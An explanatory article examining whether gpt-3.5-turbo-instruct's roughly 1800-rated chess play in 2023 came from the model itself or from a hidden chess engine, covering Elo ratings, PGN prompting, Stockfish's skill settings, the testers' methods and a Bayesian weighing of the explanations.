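# Do language models that play strong chess choose their own moves, or does a hidden chess engine?

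## What happened in 2023, and why did people suspect a chess engine?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. In September 2023, users discovered that one of these models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, could play whole games of chess at about the level of a good club player. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released it as a general tool for producing text, and the company's better-known models often could not finish a game without breaking the rules. Some observers suspected that the model was not choosing its own moves, and that OpenAI's servers were detecting chess notation in the incoming text and secretly taking the reply from a chess engine, a program built to choose chess moves.

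The dispute mattered beyond chess because people used the games as evidence about whether language models can reason. Acher recounts in *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) that Joel Eriksson, one of the first people to reproduce the result, directed a follow-up post at Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models. Eriksson argued that the games refuted the claim that such models cannot reason or build an internal picture of the world. His argument would fail if an engine had supplied the moves.

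### How an engine plays, and how a text predictor plays

A chess engine chooses its moves by search. From the current position, it generates its legal moves, the opponent's legal replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It then scores the resulting positions and picks the move that leaves it best off, assuming the opponent replies as well as possible. Most tests of language models use Stockfish, a free, open-source engine. Acher puts its estimated rating at full power above 3500, while Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent times, has never reached 2900. Testers use Stockfish's skill settings to weaken it and give an amateur-level opponent a chance.

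These ratings are Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

An 1800 player should score about 64% of the points against a 1700 player and about 24% against a 2000 player. Against full-strength Stockfish, the same player could expect roughly one point in 18,000 games. A rating is relative to the pool of opponents behind it, so an 1800 from games against a weakened engine is not quite equivalent to an 1800 from club tournaments.

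A plain language model has no built-in search procedure. To get a move out of one, testers rely on the fact that the internet is full of written-out games, mostly in Portable Game Notation, or PGN. A PGN record has a few header lines with the players' names and ratings, followed by the list of moves. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, describes the method, which is simply to give the model the beginning of such a record and let it carry on. A prompt of this kind might look like this:

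```
[White "Carlsen, Magnus"]
[Black "Anand, Viswanathan"]
[WhiteElo "2860"]
[BlackElo "2780"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

White has moved a pawn to e4, Black has moved a pawn to e5, and each side has brought out a knight (N). The text stops where White's third move belongs. A model whose training text included many games will probably continue with Bb5, a bishop move that is one of the most common in this position. The tester adds that move and the opponent's reply to the record, then sends the full record again. The grandmaster names are meant to make a high-quality game the likely continuation, though Carlini, whose headers listed Garry Kasparov against Carlsen, guessed that they made little difference.

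Nothing in that prompt states where the pieces stand. A second notation does: Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, packs a single position into one line and leaves out how it arose. The position above becomes:

```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3
```

The FEN line describes the board from Black's back row down to White's, with capitals for White's pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The characters at the end record whose turn it is, who may still castle, whether a pawn can capture *en passant* (a special capture available for one move only), and two move counters. FEN suits an engine because search needs a position to start from. A PGN prompt is closer to blindfold chess, because the model has to work out whatever it needs to know about the board from the list of moves each time it moves. Carlini points out that even making a legal move takes a good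 deal of information. For instance, a piece that shields its king from attack can't move out of the way, and a king can't castle through an attacked square.

One accident in Carlini's games shows how literally the model continues text. A colleague of his castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O. Carlini's program left no space after the move, so the model added "-O" to it instead of starting its own move. The result was O-O-O, which means castling queenside.

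### Completion models, chat models and closed models

At the time, OpenAI sold access to completion models, which continue any text they receive, and chat models, which are trained further to answer messages. This further training typically uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of the answers guide the process. The new chess-playing model took input like a completion model, but OpenAI had also tuned it to follow instructions, hence the "instruct" in its name.

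In July 2023 OpenAI had named this unglamorous model as the replacement for older completion models it was about to retire. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes OpenAI's comparison of the model to those of the era of GPT-3, which dates from 2020: "Similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models".

Like OpenAI's other leading models of the time, this one was closed. A customer sends text over the internet and gets text back. The customer can also choose a few settings, such as the maximum length of the reply and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks among likely continuations. The model's weights (the numbers in the network that training adjusts), the training data and any software between the customer and the model stay on OpenAI's machines. A customer can therefore run as many tests as they can afford, but cannot see how a move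 is produced.

### September 2023

Expectations were low before that month. Acher had found that GPT-3 proposed many illegal moves, and in the summer of 2023 he reported that ChatGPT running GPT-4 had lost to Chessman Elite, a beginner-level chess computer from the 1990s. In early September, Grant Slatton (2023) wrote on Twitter that GPT-4 could not play chess. He had hoped to build a bot with a rating of about 1000. He tried long instructions, descriptions of the board and prompts that made the model reason step by step, but GPT-4 still lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

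On 18 September OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and Slatton changed his mind the same day. He wrote that the new model played at around 1800 Elo. He had replaced his long instructions with a PGN prompt in the style of a grandmaster game, and he entered Stockfish's moves by hand. The model never attempted an illegal move. It easily beat Stockfish level 4 on the chess site Lichess, which he estimated at about 1700, and lost "respectably" to level 5, which he estimated at 2000. Under the Elo formula, these are the results to expect from an 1800 player, though a few games are too few to measure a rating precisely.

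Slatton also noticed that, in games it lost, the model could make a bad move and then predict the Stockfish reply that punished it. He thought that adding even a tiny amount of search would push the model's rating past 2000. These mistakes are some evidence against a hidden engine, since an engine that looks one reply ahead would usually find the punishing reply before choosing its move. They don't rule one out, because a deliberately weakened engine will sometimes play a move that its own search has shown to be inferior.

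Other people repeated the experiment almost immediately, and several of their reports appear in Slatton's thread. One user got the model to beat level 4 with the same kind of prompt and published the code. Another automated the process, ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and also estimated the model's rating at about 1800. In those games, 99.7% of some 8,000 moves were legal, leaving roughly two dozen illegal ones. A third user tried to confuse the model by giving away pieces and making awkward moves. The model made no errors in that game, although it had made an illegal move late in an earlier, more normal one.

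Four days after the release, Carlini wrote that he had connected the model to Lichess, where anyone with an account could challenge it. He had played a few dozen games against it himself and had seen no invalid move in at least a few thousand moves. He wrote that GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making an illegal move, while the new model could beat him. In a game it lost to one of his colleagues, the model sacrificed a rook for an attack that looked dangerous but did not work, which he thought was how a human plays. Acher later used a larger set of games to estimate the model's rating at about 1750.

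These testers used different code and mostly played separate games, so a simple mistake by one of them cannot explain the result. But they were all sending text to the same company's servers, so they could not check what produced it.

### What Boris Power said

Boris Power, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had mentioned the figure of 1800 earlier. He told another Twitter user that he didn't think anything had been published, and added, "ELO is around 1800". Acher lists the remark next to the September reports, which makes it easy to read as official confirmation of them.

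The dates rule out that reading. Twitter encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and the ID in Acher's link dates Power's remark to 11 August 2023, more than five weeks before gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out. Slatton thought Power was talking about GPT-4. He had evidently doubted the claim because of his own failure with GPT-4, but after seeing the new model he wrote that he now believed it. He thought the underlying models could play chess and that the RLHF training that turns them into chat models damaged this ability.

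If Slatton was right, the skill was never confined to one model, which weakens the case for a special trick. But customers had access only to the chat version of GPT-4, so outsiders could not check. Power did not give the number of games, the prompt or the opponent, and he worked for the company under suspicion. His remark does show that people inside OpenAI had an estimate of chess strength before the public took an interest, but a suspicious reader could count that against the company as easily as in its favor.

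### How the suspicion grew

An early version of the accusation concerned a different model, GPT-4. In late September 2023 Dietrich Kappe, a member of the computer-chess forum TalkChess, described a game against it in ChatGPT in the thread *Skynet awakens*. On its twelfth move the chatbot illegally castled queenside with its own queen between king and rook, and more illegal moves followed. When Kappe asked why, it described a textbook procedure with a search algorithm and an evaluation of positions. Kappe took this to mean that ChatGPT was passing the moves to a conventional, if weak, engine. Another member, Carl Bicknell, asked the chatbot many similar questions and got the opposite answer, that it had no search built in and relied on patterns from its training text. Neither answer is good evidence, because a chatbot's description of its own workings is generated text like the rest of its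 output. The illegal castling also counts against Kappe's explanation, since conventional engines do not castle through their own queen.

The suspicion reached a much larger public in November 2024, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. According to *Rauno's Shortform*, Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest setting, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than the others. Dynomight offered four possible explanations, none of which was a hidden engine. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* covered the puzzle for hardware enthusiasts. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, crescit_eundo's thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* drew 696 points and a long argument.

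The argument began with a comment from a user called swiftcoder, who suggested that OpenAI had considered chess a benchmark worth "winning", had built a special case for it into this one model, and had not bothered to carry it over to later models once the press lost interest. In a reply, scott_w introduced the idea of an engine, suggesting that perhaps the model had learned only to recognise a chess game and hand it over to one. When another user asked for proof, scott_w agreed that there was none and called the idea entirely hypothetical. Dynomight later wrote, in a follow-up that derefr quotes, that "many, many people" had suggested the model must be calling an external engine.

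### The case at its strongest

One reason to suspect an engine is that only one model out of 13 plays well, and newer models from the same company play badly. Skills in language models tend to carry over from one generation to the next, whereas a special feature that somebody built once and then dropped would produce this pattern. The feature would also have been easy to build. As scott_w noted in crescit_eundo's thread, chess is written in about three standard formats, which are easy for a program to recognise. Free engines with adjustable strength already existed.

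Commenters in the same thread also alleged a motive, which was that OpenAI wanted publicity from making its system look more capable than it was. One of them, nerdponx, pointed out that a hidden engine would mean deceiving customers and investors as well as the public. Companies have done comparable things. Commenters mentioned Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and changed their behaviour, and compilers that recognise a benchmark program and substitute a canned result.

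The accusers also pointed to Evals, OpenAI's public collection of tests for language models. Within days of the first reports, a post in Slatton's thread noted that somebody had added a chess test to the collection six months earlier. A year later, a participant in the Hacker News thread cited the same test as confirmation that OpenAI had been targeting chess.

Finally, nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model. In crescit_eundo's thread, bambax wrote, "That's the problem with closed models, we can never know what they're doing", and compared the model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player inside. With chat models, customers cannot be sure what text the model receives. A participant in gregorymichael's thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and Chess* complained that OpenAI always surrounds the user's words with text the user never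 sees. A guide called *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If OpenAI kept to that date, outsiders can no longer query the model and have only the games and measurements that people saved.

The suggested motive seems the weakest part of this case. A company that rigged a chess result for publicity would presumably publicise it, and OpenAI did not. Users found the skill by chance in a model whose official purpose was to replace older products. The chess test is also weak evidence. *Registry Info*, a listing of the Evals collection, shows it as a 230-byte file among tests on anagrams, the game Connect 4 and Belarusian vocabulary, and nobody supposes that OpenAI built hidden tools to pass those other tests. Even if OpenAI did set out to do well on the chess test, the obvious method would be to train the model on more chess games.

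The claim that OpenAI special-cased chess is ambiguous. In crescit_eundo's thread, dmurray asked whether people meant extra training that put the skill into the model's own weights, or a copy of Stockfish running beside it. Only the second is a hidden engine call, but much of the evidence for special-casing fits the first equally well. derefr later suggested a possibility in between. When the system recognised chess notation, it might switch to another language model trained mostly on chess, or activate a small set of additional weights for chess. No engine would be running, but the general-purpose model would not be playing unaided either.

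According to derefr, Dynomight argued against the engine theory on the grounds that such an arrangement would be fragile and that everyone in the company would know about it. The second objection is a guess about how OpenAI works internally. It also only partly applies to derefr's version of the theory, because colleagues could know about a general switching system without knowing that someone had tried it on chess.

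### Would it be wrong to use an engine?

A fair number of participants saw no problem with a model using a chess engine. In crescit_eundo's thread, gamerDude wrote that a managing model that hands work to specialised programs is exactly what AI needs. The user sanderjd argued that an agent told to win at chess makes a good decision when it delegates to something good at chess, as a sensible person would. Another, mkipper, made the practical argument that a student who wants to check some algebra may not know that algebra software exists, and benefits from a model that passes the problem to it. ChatGPT was already running Python code to do calculations.

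Most of these people were defending delegation done openly. One of them, cruffle_duffle, said there would be no problem if OpenAI admitted to it. Even scott_w, who had first brought up the engine, allowed that an advertised ability to pass requests to suitable systems would be somewhat impressive, but rejected the comparison with Python. A model that writes a program and runs it has done part of the work itself, whereas a server that detects chess moves and sends them to Stockfish has bypassed the model. Disclosure would settle whether OpenAI had misled its customers, but Eriksson's argument against the critics would still fail, because it depends on the moves coming from the language model.

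## What would each explanation lead us to expect?

People who said that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was "using an engine" could have meant several arrangements. Some would occasionally let an illegal move through and others almost never would, so it helps to work out what each one predicts before looking at the games.

The simplest explanation is learned play, in which the network's own weights produce each move as a likely continuation of the text, with no other program involved.

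If the provider uses a hidden engine, its servers take the move from that engine. In the Hacker News thread that crescit_eundo started, jackcviers3 described one way to do this. OpenAI would train the model to request a chess tool, and the server would hold back the reply until the engine returned a move. A cruder version needs no training, only a program that recognises chess notation before the input reaches the model. Either way, somebody has to choose the engine's strength, and an engine at full power plays very differently from one weakened to club level.

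A rules checker would help much less than a chess engine, because it can identify legal moves but not good ones. It might reject an illegal move and prompt the model for another, or block illegal continuations as the model writes. Any skill beyond making legal moves would still come from the model. The checker could run on the provider's servers or in the tester's own program.

If the system switches to separate chess weights, as derefr suggested, a neural network would still produce the moves, but we could infer little from them about what the general-purpose model had learned.

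Finally, a model can call an engine in a way the user can see. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct returned plain text with no record of tool use, so this can't be what people saw in 2023. This explanation matters more for later models, which often come with tools.

### Weakening Stockfish

Under the Elo formula, an engine rated 3500 should drop about one point in 5,600 games against an opponent rated 2000. Slatton's model lost to an opponent he estimated to be at that level, so a full-strength engine was almost certainly not choosing the model's moves.

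We would expect something different from a weakened engine. Stockfish's guide to its settings, *UCI & Commands*, lists a Skill Level from 0 to 20, where 20 is full strength, and a target rating, UCI_Elo, from 1320 to 3190. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program converts the target rating into a skill level, so both settings work the same way.

Below full strength, Stockfish finds at least four candidate moves and scores them. It then adds a bonus to each score and plays the move with the highest total. The bonus is:

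bonus = (w × gap + spread × r) / 128, where w = 120 − 2 × skill level

Here, gap is how far the candidate falls short of the best move. Spread is the difference between the best and worst candidates, capped at the value of one pawn. The program draws r at random for each candidate, from 0 up to just below w. The first term shrinks the best move's lead, and the second adds a random amount.

Suppose the best move keeps the game even and another candidate loses a knight, worth about three pawns. At level 10, the first term cuts the three-pawn gap to 0.66 pawns, and each move then gets a random bonus of up to 0.77 pawns. Between these two moves alone, the one that loses the knight scores higher about 1.4% of the time at level 10 and about 32% of the time at level 0.

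The skill level also sets the search depth at which Stockfish makes this choice, which is depth 1 at level 0 and depth 11 at level 10. At low levels, Stockfish therefore bases its choice on a shallower search, and it also sometimes plays a worse move than the best one it found.

A weakened engine still chooses only among legal moves, however low its level. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026), an entry in a log of Stockfish versions, describes a rare exception, a bug that could make a weakened Stockfish crash or return an illegal move in endgames covered by tablebases, which are databases of solved positions. The bug, which the developers fixed in July 2026, required installed tablebases and a board with very few pieces left, so it could not explain an illegal move in the middle of a game.

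The software around the engine is a more likely source of illegal moves. It has to turn the customer's text into a position, and if it misreads the game, the engine may return a move that is legal only in the wrong position. Stockfish leaves most of the checking to this software, and an illegal position may crash the engine. But converting PGN is routine, and free, well-tested software can do it, so such errors should be rare.

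A rating of 1800 therefore fits a weakened engine about as well as it fits learned play. An engine's target rating need not match a club rating exactly. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), the developer who added the setting calls its link to an outside rating list "a bit weak". Someone who wanted a club-level opponent could adjust the setting until the results looked right.

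The company would have had to weaken the engine on purpose, though. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), written by a chess amateur, reports that an engine is more than strong enough even with one second per move. Giving Stockfish less time to save computing costs would not bring it down to 1800. A company wanting to impress people with its chess would also have had some reason to leave the engine stronger. Perhaps it feared that superhuman play would reveal the engine, but that is a further assumption.

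### The mistakes a weakened engine makes

*Neural Networks for Chess* reports that the commercial engine Fritz, when handicapped, would often give away a piece early and then play like a grandmaster for the rest of the game. Weak human players make mistakes throughout the game, overlooking pins and longer combinations and misjudging positions.

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) measured this difference in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They limited Stockfish to search depths from 1 to 15 and checked how often each version chose the move a human had played in games on Lichess. Every version matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, and overall agreement was only 33% to 41%. If a shallow search resembled weak human play, the shallow versions should have matched weak players best. They did not test the Skill Level setting, whose random lapses could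 look different, but nothing in the formula above is designed to imitate people.

The same researchers built an engine that does imitate people. Maia is a set of neural networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. It plays the move it predicts a human would be most likely to make, without searching ahead. At best, it matched the human player's move close to 53% of the time, and each network was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. Maia was better than the other engines at predicting blunders.

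Human-looking mistakes would count against a weakened Stockfish, but they would not rule out a server secretly running Maia, an engine trained to imitate human play. Engine-like moves would not prove that an engine was running either, because a language model trained on an engine's moves could play the same way.

### Predictions

The table gives the typical expectation for each explanation, with Stockfish as the engine.

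| Explanation | Illegal moves | Kind of error | Higher temperature | Same position, different earlier moves | Prompt wording | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned play | Occasional, more often in long or odd games | Human-like oversights; losing track of pieces | More varied and usually weaker moves | Play may change | Play may change | Weaker play, more illegal moves |
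| Full-strength engine | Almost none | Very few that a club player could exploit | No effect | No effect, except on draws by repetition | No effect once the server recognises chess | No loss of strength |
| Weakened engine | Almost none | Random lapses among sound moves | No effect, but moves vary even at zero | As for full strength | As for full strength | No special loss of strength |
| Learned play with a rules checker | None reach the board | As for learned play, plus arbitrary moves after a rejection | Weaker but legal moves | Play may change | Play may change | Weaker but legal moves |
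| Separate chess weights | Few | Depends on the games in training | More varied and usually weaker moves | Play may change | Stated ratings may matter most | Some loss of strength |
| Visible tool use | Almost none if the model copies the move correctly | That of the engine | May affect whether the model calls the tool | Little effect | May affect whether the model calls the tool | No loss if the tool receives the right position |

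The predictions in the temperature column depend on where the randomness comes from. If a server inserts an engine's move after the language model has picked its continuation, the temperature setting can't affect that move. A weakened Stockfish has its own randomness, so it should give different moves in the same position even when the customer sets the temperature to zero. Language models running on shared servers aren't perfectly repeatable at zero either, so a tester would need to compare how much the moves vary, not just check whether they vary.

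An engine mostly ignores how a position arose. Stockfish's guide recommends sending it the earlier moves, but only so that it can handle draws by repetition correctly. A language model reading PGN has only those moves to work from. If they are bizarre, it may lose track of the board or continue the game as bad players would, and either would make its next move worse. Maia is again an exception, because its input includes the previous 12 half-moves (six by each player).

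The wording of the prompt should also affect a text predictor's moves. Carlini describes the model as maximising the likelihood of the game text, which is different from maximising the chance of winning. Headers that name two beginners should therefore make weak moves more likely. If White plays a joke opening such as the Bongcloud, which brings the king out on the second move, a text predictor should be more likely to follow it with another joke move, whereas an engine would try to exploit the weak opening.

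The header test can't rule out a hidden engine, because a server could use very little code to read the two ratings in the header and pass one to Stockfish as a target. Separate chess weights could also respond to ratings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess model that takes a skill level as input. Its developers set this to 2,500 in one version and to the opponent's strength in another. A change in play would be harder to explain with a hidden engine if it followed a change to wording that carries no information about strength, as long as the text was still recognisable as chess.

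In crescit_eundo's thread, shaky-carrousel suggested settling the question with a newly invented chess variant. Two other users, dmurray and gliptic, pointed out that a language model and Stockfish would both fail. Stockfish plays only standard chess and two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares, Chess960 and Double Chess960. Strange positions under the ordinary rules make a better test, because an engine calculates from whatever legal position it receives, while a language model has to generalize from the more normal games it learned from.

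When a player in check has only one legal move, the rules checker ensures that the model plays it. In an open position with 40 legal moves, the checker doesn't help the model choose a good one. A model that no longer represented the board accurately would still make legal moves there, but they would often be pointless.

### From predictions to odds

A reader commenting on Dynomight's post was ready to bet money that the model was calling an engine. The reader gave two reasons. Language models should not be able to play a good game past the opening, and OpenAI had a poor record on ethics and transparency. These reasons do different jobs, and a standard formula from probability theory keeps them apart:

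posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence given learned play) / P(evidence given an engine call)

The prior odds are the odds of learned play against an engine call before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under learned play divided by its probability under an engine call. A ratio above 1 favours learned play, a ratio below 1 favours the engine, and a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. The reader's distrust of OpenAI belongs in the prior odds. The claim about what language models can do concerns the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and experiments with other language models can test it.

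The numbers in this example are illustrative. A sceptic considers only learned play and an engine call, and gives learned play a 20% chance, so its prior odds are 1 to 4. A tester then finds an illegal move in a batch of games. Suppose a batch has a 60% chance of containing one under learned play, and a 2% chance under an engine call, where a software error could produce one. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.02, or 30, which raises the odds to 7.5 to 1. The sceptic should now give learned play a probability of about 88%.

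Under these assumptions, an illegal move is strong evidence against the engine. A batch with no illegal moves would have been fairly weak evidence for it, because the ratio would have been 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41, and the probability of learned play would have fallen from 20% to about 9%.

If a second batch also contains an illegal move, it should raise the odds by less than the first did, because a second illegal move is less surprising under an engine call. If faulty conversion software produced the first one, it will probably produce more. Suppose that, after the first, the chance of another is 50% under the engine explanation and 80% under learned play. The second batch then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which raises them to 12 to 1 rather than the 225 to 1 that another factor of 30 would give.

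The same caution applies across the columns of the table. A recogniser that failed to activate the engine whenever the text looked unusual could produce sensitivity to earlier moves, to prompt wording and to unfamiliar positions, so finding all three is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Similarly, ten testers who send similar prompts to the same model provide much less than ten times the evidence of one.

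That unreliable recogniser is an example of a rescuing assumption, one added to protect an explanation from awkward evidence. Such an assumption may be true, but it gets only part of the explanation's initial probability. Suppose that, of the 80% the sceptic gave the engine explanation, 72 points belong to a call that works every time and 8 to one that works only sometimes. If the unreliable call is as likely as learned play to produce an illegal move, then after one appears, learned play has a probability of about 66% instead of 88%. The engine explanation keeps about 34%, roughly three-quarters of it in the unreliable version. The assumption helps only as far as the sceptic thought an unreliable call plausible beforehand, so it would be wrong to give that version the full 80 points after seeing the illegal move.

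An unreliable call to a hidden engine also can't explain all of the chess, because the language model has to supply the move whenever the call fails. If calls fail often, the model must be a decent player, or its moves would ruin games that the engine was playing well. If they fail very rarely, the failures can't explain many illegal moves or large changes in strength.

Another assumption of this kind is that OpenAI removed the feature from later models. It explains why those models play badly, but the original engine theory did not predict the removal. derefr saw a similar problem with the idea of separate chess weights, since one might expect newer models to use the same switching system.

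The engine explanation can fit any set of games if enough assumptions are added to it. If calls to the engine failed exactly where a text predictor would struggle, the games would look the same as if the model had learned to play. Only more direct checks, such as examining token probabilities or response times, might then distinguish the two explanations.

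## How was playing strength measured, and could the test program have helped?

All claims about how well gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played depend on software that the testers wrote. A test program sent the model the game so far, read its move, dealt with errors and usually ran the opponent. If the program corrected the model's mistakes, the rating would overstate the model's skill, even if there was no engine on OpenAI's servers.

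### Acher's games

Mathieu Acher ran the most detailed of the 2023 tests. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, he objected that most of the claims on Twitter came from a few games with one prompt against one opponent. He listed what a tester could vary, including the model, the temperature, the prompt, the colour of the pieces and the strength of the opponent. He counted 2,880 combinations, which would have required 28,800 games at ten games each. OpenAI charged for every request and Acher had set himself a budget of $100, so he tried only a sample.

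gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played 573 of his games, 401 as White and 172 as Black. Of these, 439 were ordinary games against Stockfish. In another 61, the opponent picked its moves at random from the legal ones, and in the remaining 73 the model and Stockfish took over after ten random opening moves. Acher based the rating on the 439 ordinary games. A random player has no established rating, and the random openings tended to leave one side well ahead before the real game began.

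His main prompt was a PGN header for an imaginary 2024 world championship game, with Magnus Carlsen (rated 2885) as White and Ian Nepomniachtchi (2812) as Black. In 99 of the games against Stockfish, he instead used a header with jumbled names and lower ratings, which made no clear difference. Both headers listed the result as a win for White, which is odd when the text predictor is playing Black.

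He set the temperature to zero in about three-quarters of these games and to 0.8 in the rest. He also limited each reply to five or six tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. That is normally enough for a chess move but too little for commentary.

An illegal move ended the game. This is harsher than tournament chess, where a player normally gets a time penalty for the first illegal move and loses only on the second.

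### From a score to a rating

The model scored 142 points in 439 games against Stockfish. In 70 of those games, it made what Acher's program classed as an illegal move. Its score is 32.35% (142 out of 439) if those games count as losses, or 38.48% (142 out of 369) if they are excluded.

To turn these scores into ratings, Acher borrowed a method from FIDE, the international chess federation:

performance rating = average rating of the opponents + dp

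The adjustment dp comes from a table in the federation's rating regulations. In the version published by FIDE (2023), a score of 50% gives an adjustment of 0, a score of 38% gives −87 and a score of 32% gives −133. Subtracting these adjustments from Acher's ratings recovers the average strength of the opponents:

| Games counted | Score | dp | Acher's rating | Implied average opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
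| All 439 | 32.35% | −133 | 1696 | 1829 |
| The 369 legal games | 38.48% | −87 | 1743 | 1830 |

The two averages are almost the same, so the illegal moves did not occur mainly in games against unusually strong or weak opponents. The choice of formula also hardly matters, since the Elo formula given earlier produces 1701 and 1748 when applied to a single opponent of average strength.

Averaging the opponents' ratings can distort a player's rating when the opponents differ widely in strength. Suppose a player whose true rating is 1750 meets equal numbers of opponents rated 1300 and 2000. The player should score about 93% against the first group and 19% against the second, or 56% overall. The average opponent is rated 1650 and the table adds 43 points for a 56% score, so the player's calculated rating is only 1693. *Performance rating (chess)* describes an exact method, which finds the rating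 at which the expected scores against each opponent add up to the actual total. Acher's opponents ranged from about 1300 to 2000, so his figures may contain some of this error. Its size depends on how many games he played at each level.

The decision about illegal games matters more, because leaving them out raises the model's rating, especially as Black. In the legal games alone, the model was rated 1809 as Black and 1725 as White, which is surprising because White has the advantage of moving first. When Acher counted all the games, the ratings were 1671 as Black and 1715 as White. As Black, the model had often written "1-0", the notation for a White win, usually when it was losing. The program classed this as an illegal move, so discarding the illegal games also discarded many of the model's losses as Black.

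Acher's final estimate was 1750, plus or minus 50. Both numbers are judgements rather than direct results of the calculation above. He thought it fairer to rate the model at temperature zero, where it reached 1742 over all games and 1789 over legal ones, and 1750 is a round number near the lower of these. He wrote that it was hard even to provide confidence intervals, because he was unsure about Stockfish's true strength, the choice of method and the treatment of illegal moves.

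If the 439 games were independent, chance alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35 points either side of 1696, or a little less because draws reduce the scatter. A margin of 50 therefore leaves only a little room for other errors.

### How good a yardstick is Stockfish?

If every Stockfish level was really 100 points weaker than Acher believed, the model was too. Playing more games would reduce the uncertainty due to luck but wouldn't reveal this error.

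Acher first tried several ways of weakening Stockfish and found it easy to make mistakes. For example, an opponent with a target rating and one second per move might play differently on a faster computer. He settled on the Skill Level setting and took each level's rating from a comment in Stockfish's public issue tracker. He warned that these ratings were estimates for a specific version of the engine. He used Stockfish 16, and thought his hardware and other settings could also affect the results.

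A rating also needs an anchor, which is at least one player whose rating is already known. Ratings with different anchors can't be compared, according to Stockfish's FAQ. Next Chess Move's log shows that when a developer added the target-rating setting in 2019, the anchor was one engine, Goldfish. It was rated about 2000 on CCRL, a rating list for chess engines. The developer said the scale was mostly about internal consistency. A later calibration used slower games but was still tied to CCRL ratings, according to Stockfish's settings guide.

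According to a reply in the discussion *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?*, the bottom of the scale is Stockfish's strength at Skill Level 0. It doesn't correspond to any particular kind of human player either.

Acher used FIDE's table to convert a score into a rating difference. He added that difference to ratings that came from games between engines, so the result was not a FIDE rating. FIDE's scale was also under discussion at the time because of a report about ratings below 2000.

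It was also hard to say how a rating of 1750 compares with human players. Acher first placed it in the top 30% of players of blitz (fast chess) on Lichess. After a reader pointed out that Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ratings, Acher revised the figure to the top 15%, but this still assumes that 1750 is a FIDE rating.

Rated games against people would have measured the model's playing strength more directly. Carlini had put the model on Lichess, where people could play it, but when he wrote about it, he did not yet know how strong it was.

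### Karvonen's games

Adam Karvonen ran the 150 automated games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and estimated the model's rating at about 1800. According to his post in Slatton's thread, the longest game lasted 147 moves. His program and Acher's recorded similar rates of illegal moves, about 0.3% in each set of games.

His 1800 and Acher's 1750 don't conflict, because with 150 games and a roughly even score, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 55 points either way. But the agreement is only weak evidence that the scale itself is right, since both men measured the model mainly against Stockfish. Slatton's estimate has the same weakness, because his opponents were Lichess computer levels, which are also weakened versions of Stockfish. Lichess level 4, for instance, uses Skill Level 3 and limits the search to depth 5.

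The games against GPT-4 can't serve as an independent reference point for playing strength. Rauno notes that many of GPT-4's losses in Karvonen's test came from its own illegal moves, and a win by forfeit gives little information about how well the winner plays.

A modest error in the rating scale would matter little to the dispute about hidden engines, because a weakened Stockfish could match a rating of 1650 or 1850 as easily as 1750.

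### Which engine was running, and where?

Stockfish appears in nearly all of these reports, which can confuse someone who has heard that the model secretly used an engine. In the tests by Acher, Karvonen and Slatton, Stockfish was the model's opponent.

Acher's code, published with *Debunking the Chessboard*, requires the tester to install Stockfish on their own computer. OpenAI returns a few characters of text, the program reads a move from them, and the local copy of Stockfish chooses a reply. The model receives Stockfish's past moves as text, but it has no connection to the engine and doesn't see its calculations. Carlini used a similar setup, with a small Python program between the model and an engine.

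Testers also use engines to evaluate positions. Acher used Stockfish to check whether the game was really lost in the positions where the model wrote "1-0". This evaluation could not have improved the model's play, because the model had already given its answer.

Acher released the games, a log of each one and the text exchanged with the model, so a sceptic can check whether his program passed engine moves to the model or replaced its answers. Those files don't record what happened on OpenAI's servers between the request and the reply, where a hidden engine call would have taken place.

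### Second chances

A test program can make a model look more competent without running an engine, most simply by asking for another move after an illegal one. In Dynomight's 2024 comparison, the program gave OpenAI's models up to ten tries at each move and played a random legal move if all ten were illegal.

Allowing ten tries per move can hide how often a model produces illegal moves. If each try has a probability p of being legal, and the tries are independent, the probability that all ten fail is (1 − p)^10. For a model that produces a legal move on half its tries, this is 1 in 1,024. Without retries, it would get through 40 moves about once in a trillion games.

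| Legal on one try | All ten tries fail | Random moves in a 40-move game |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 4 |
| 10% | 34.9% | 14 |

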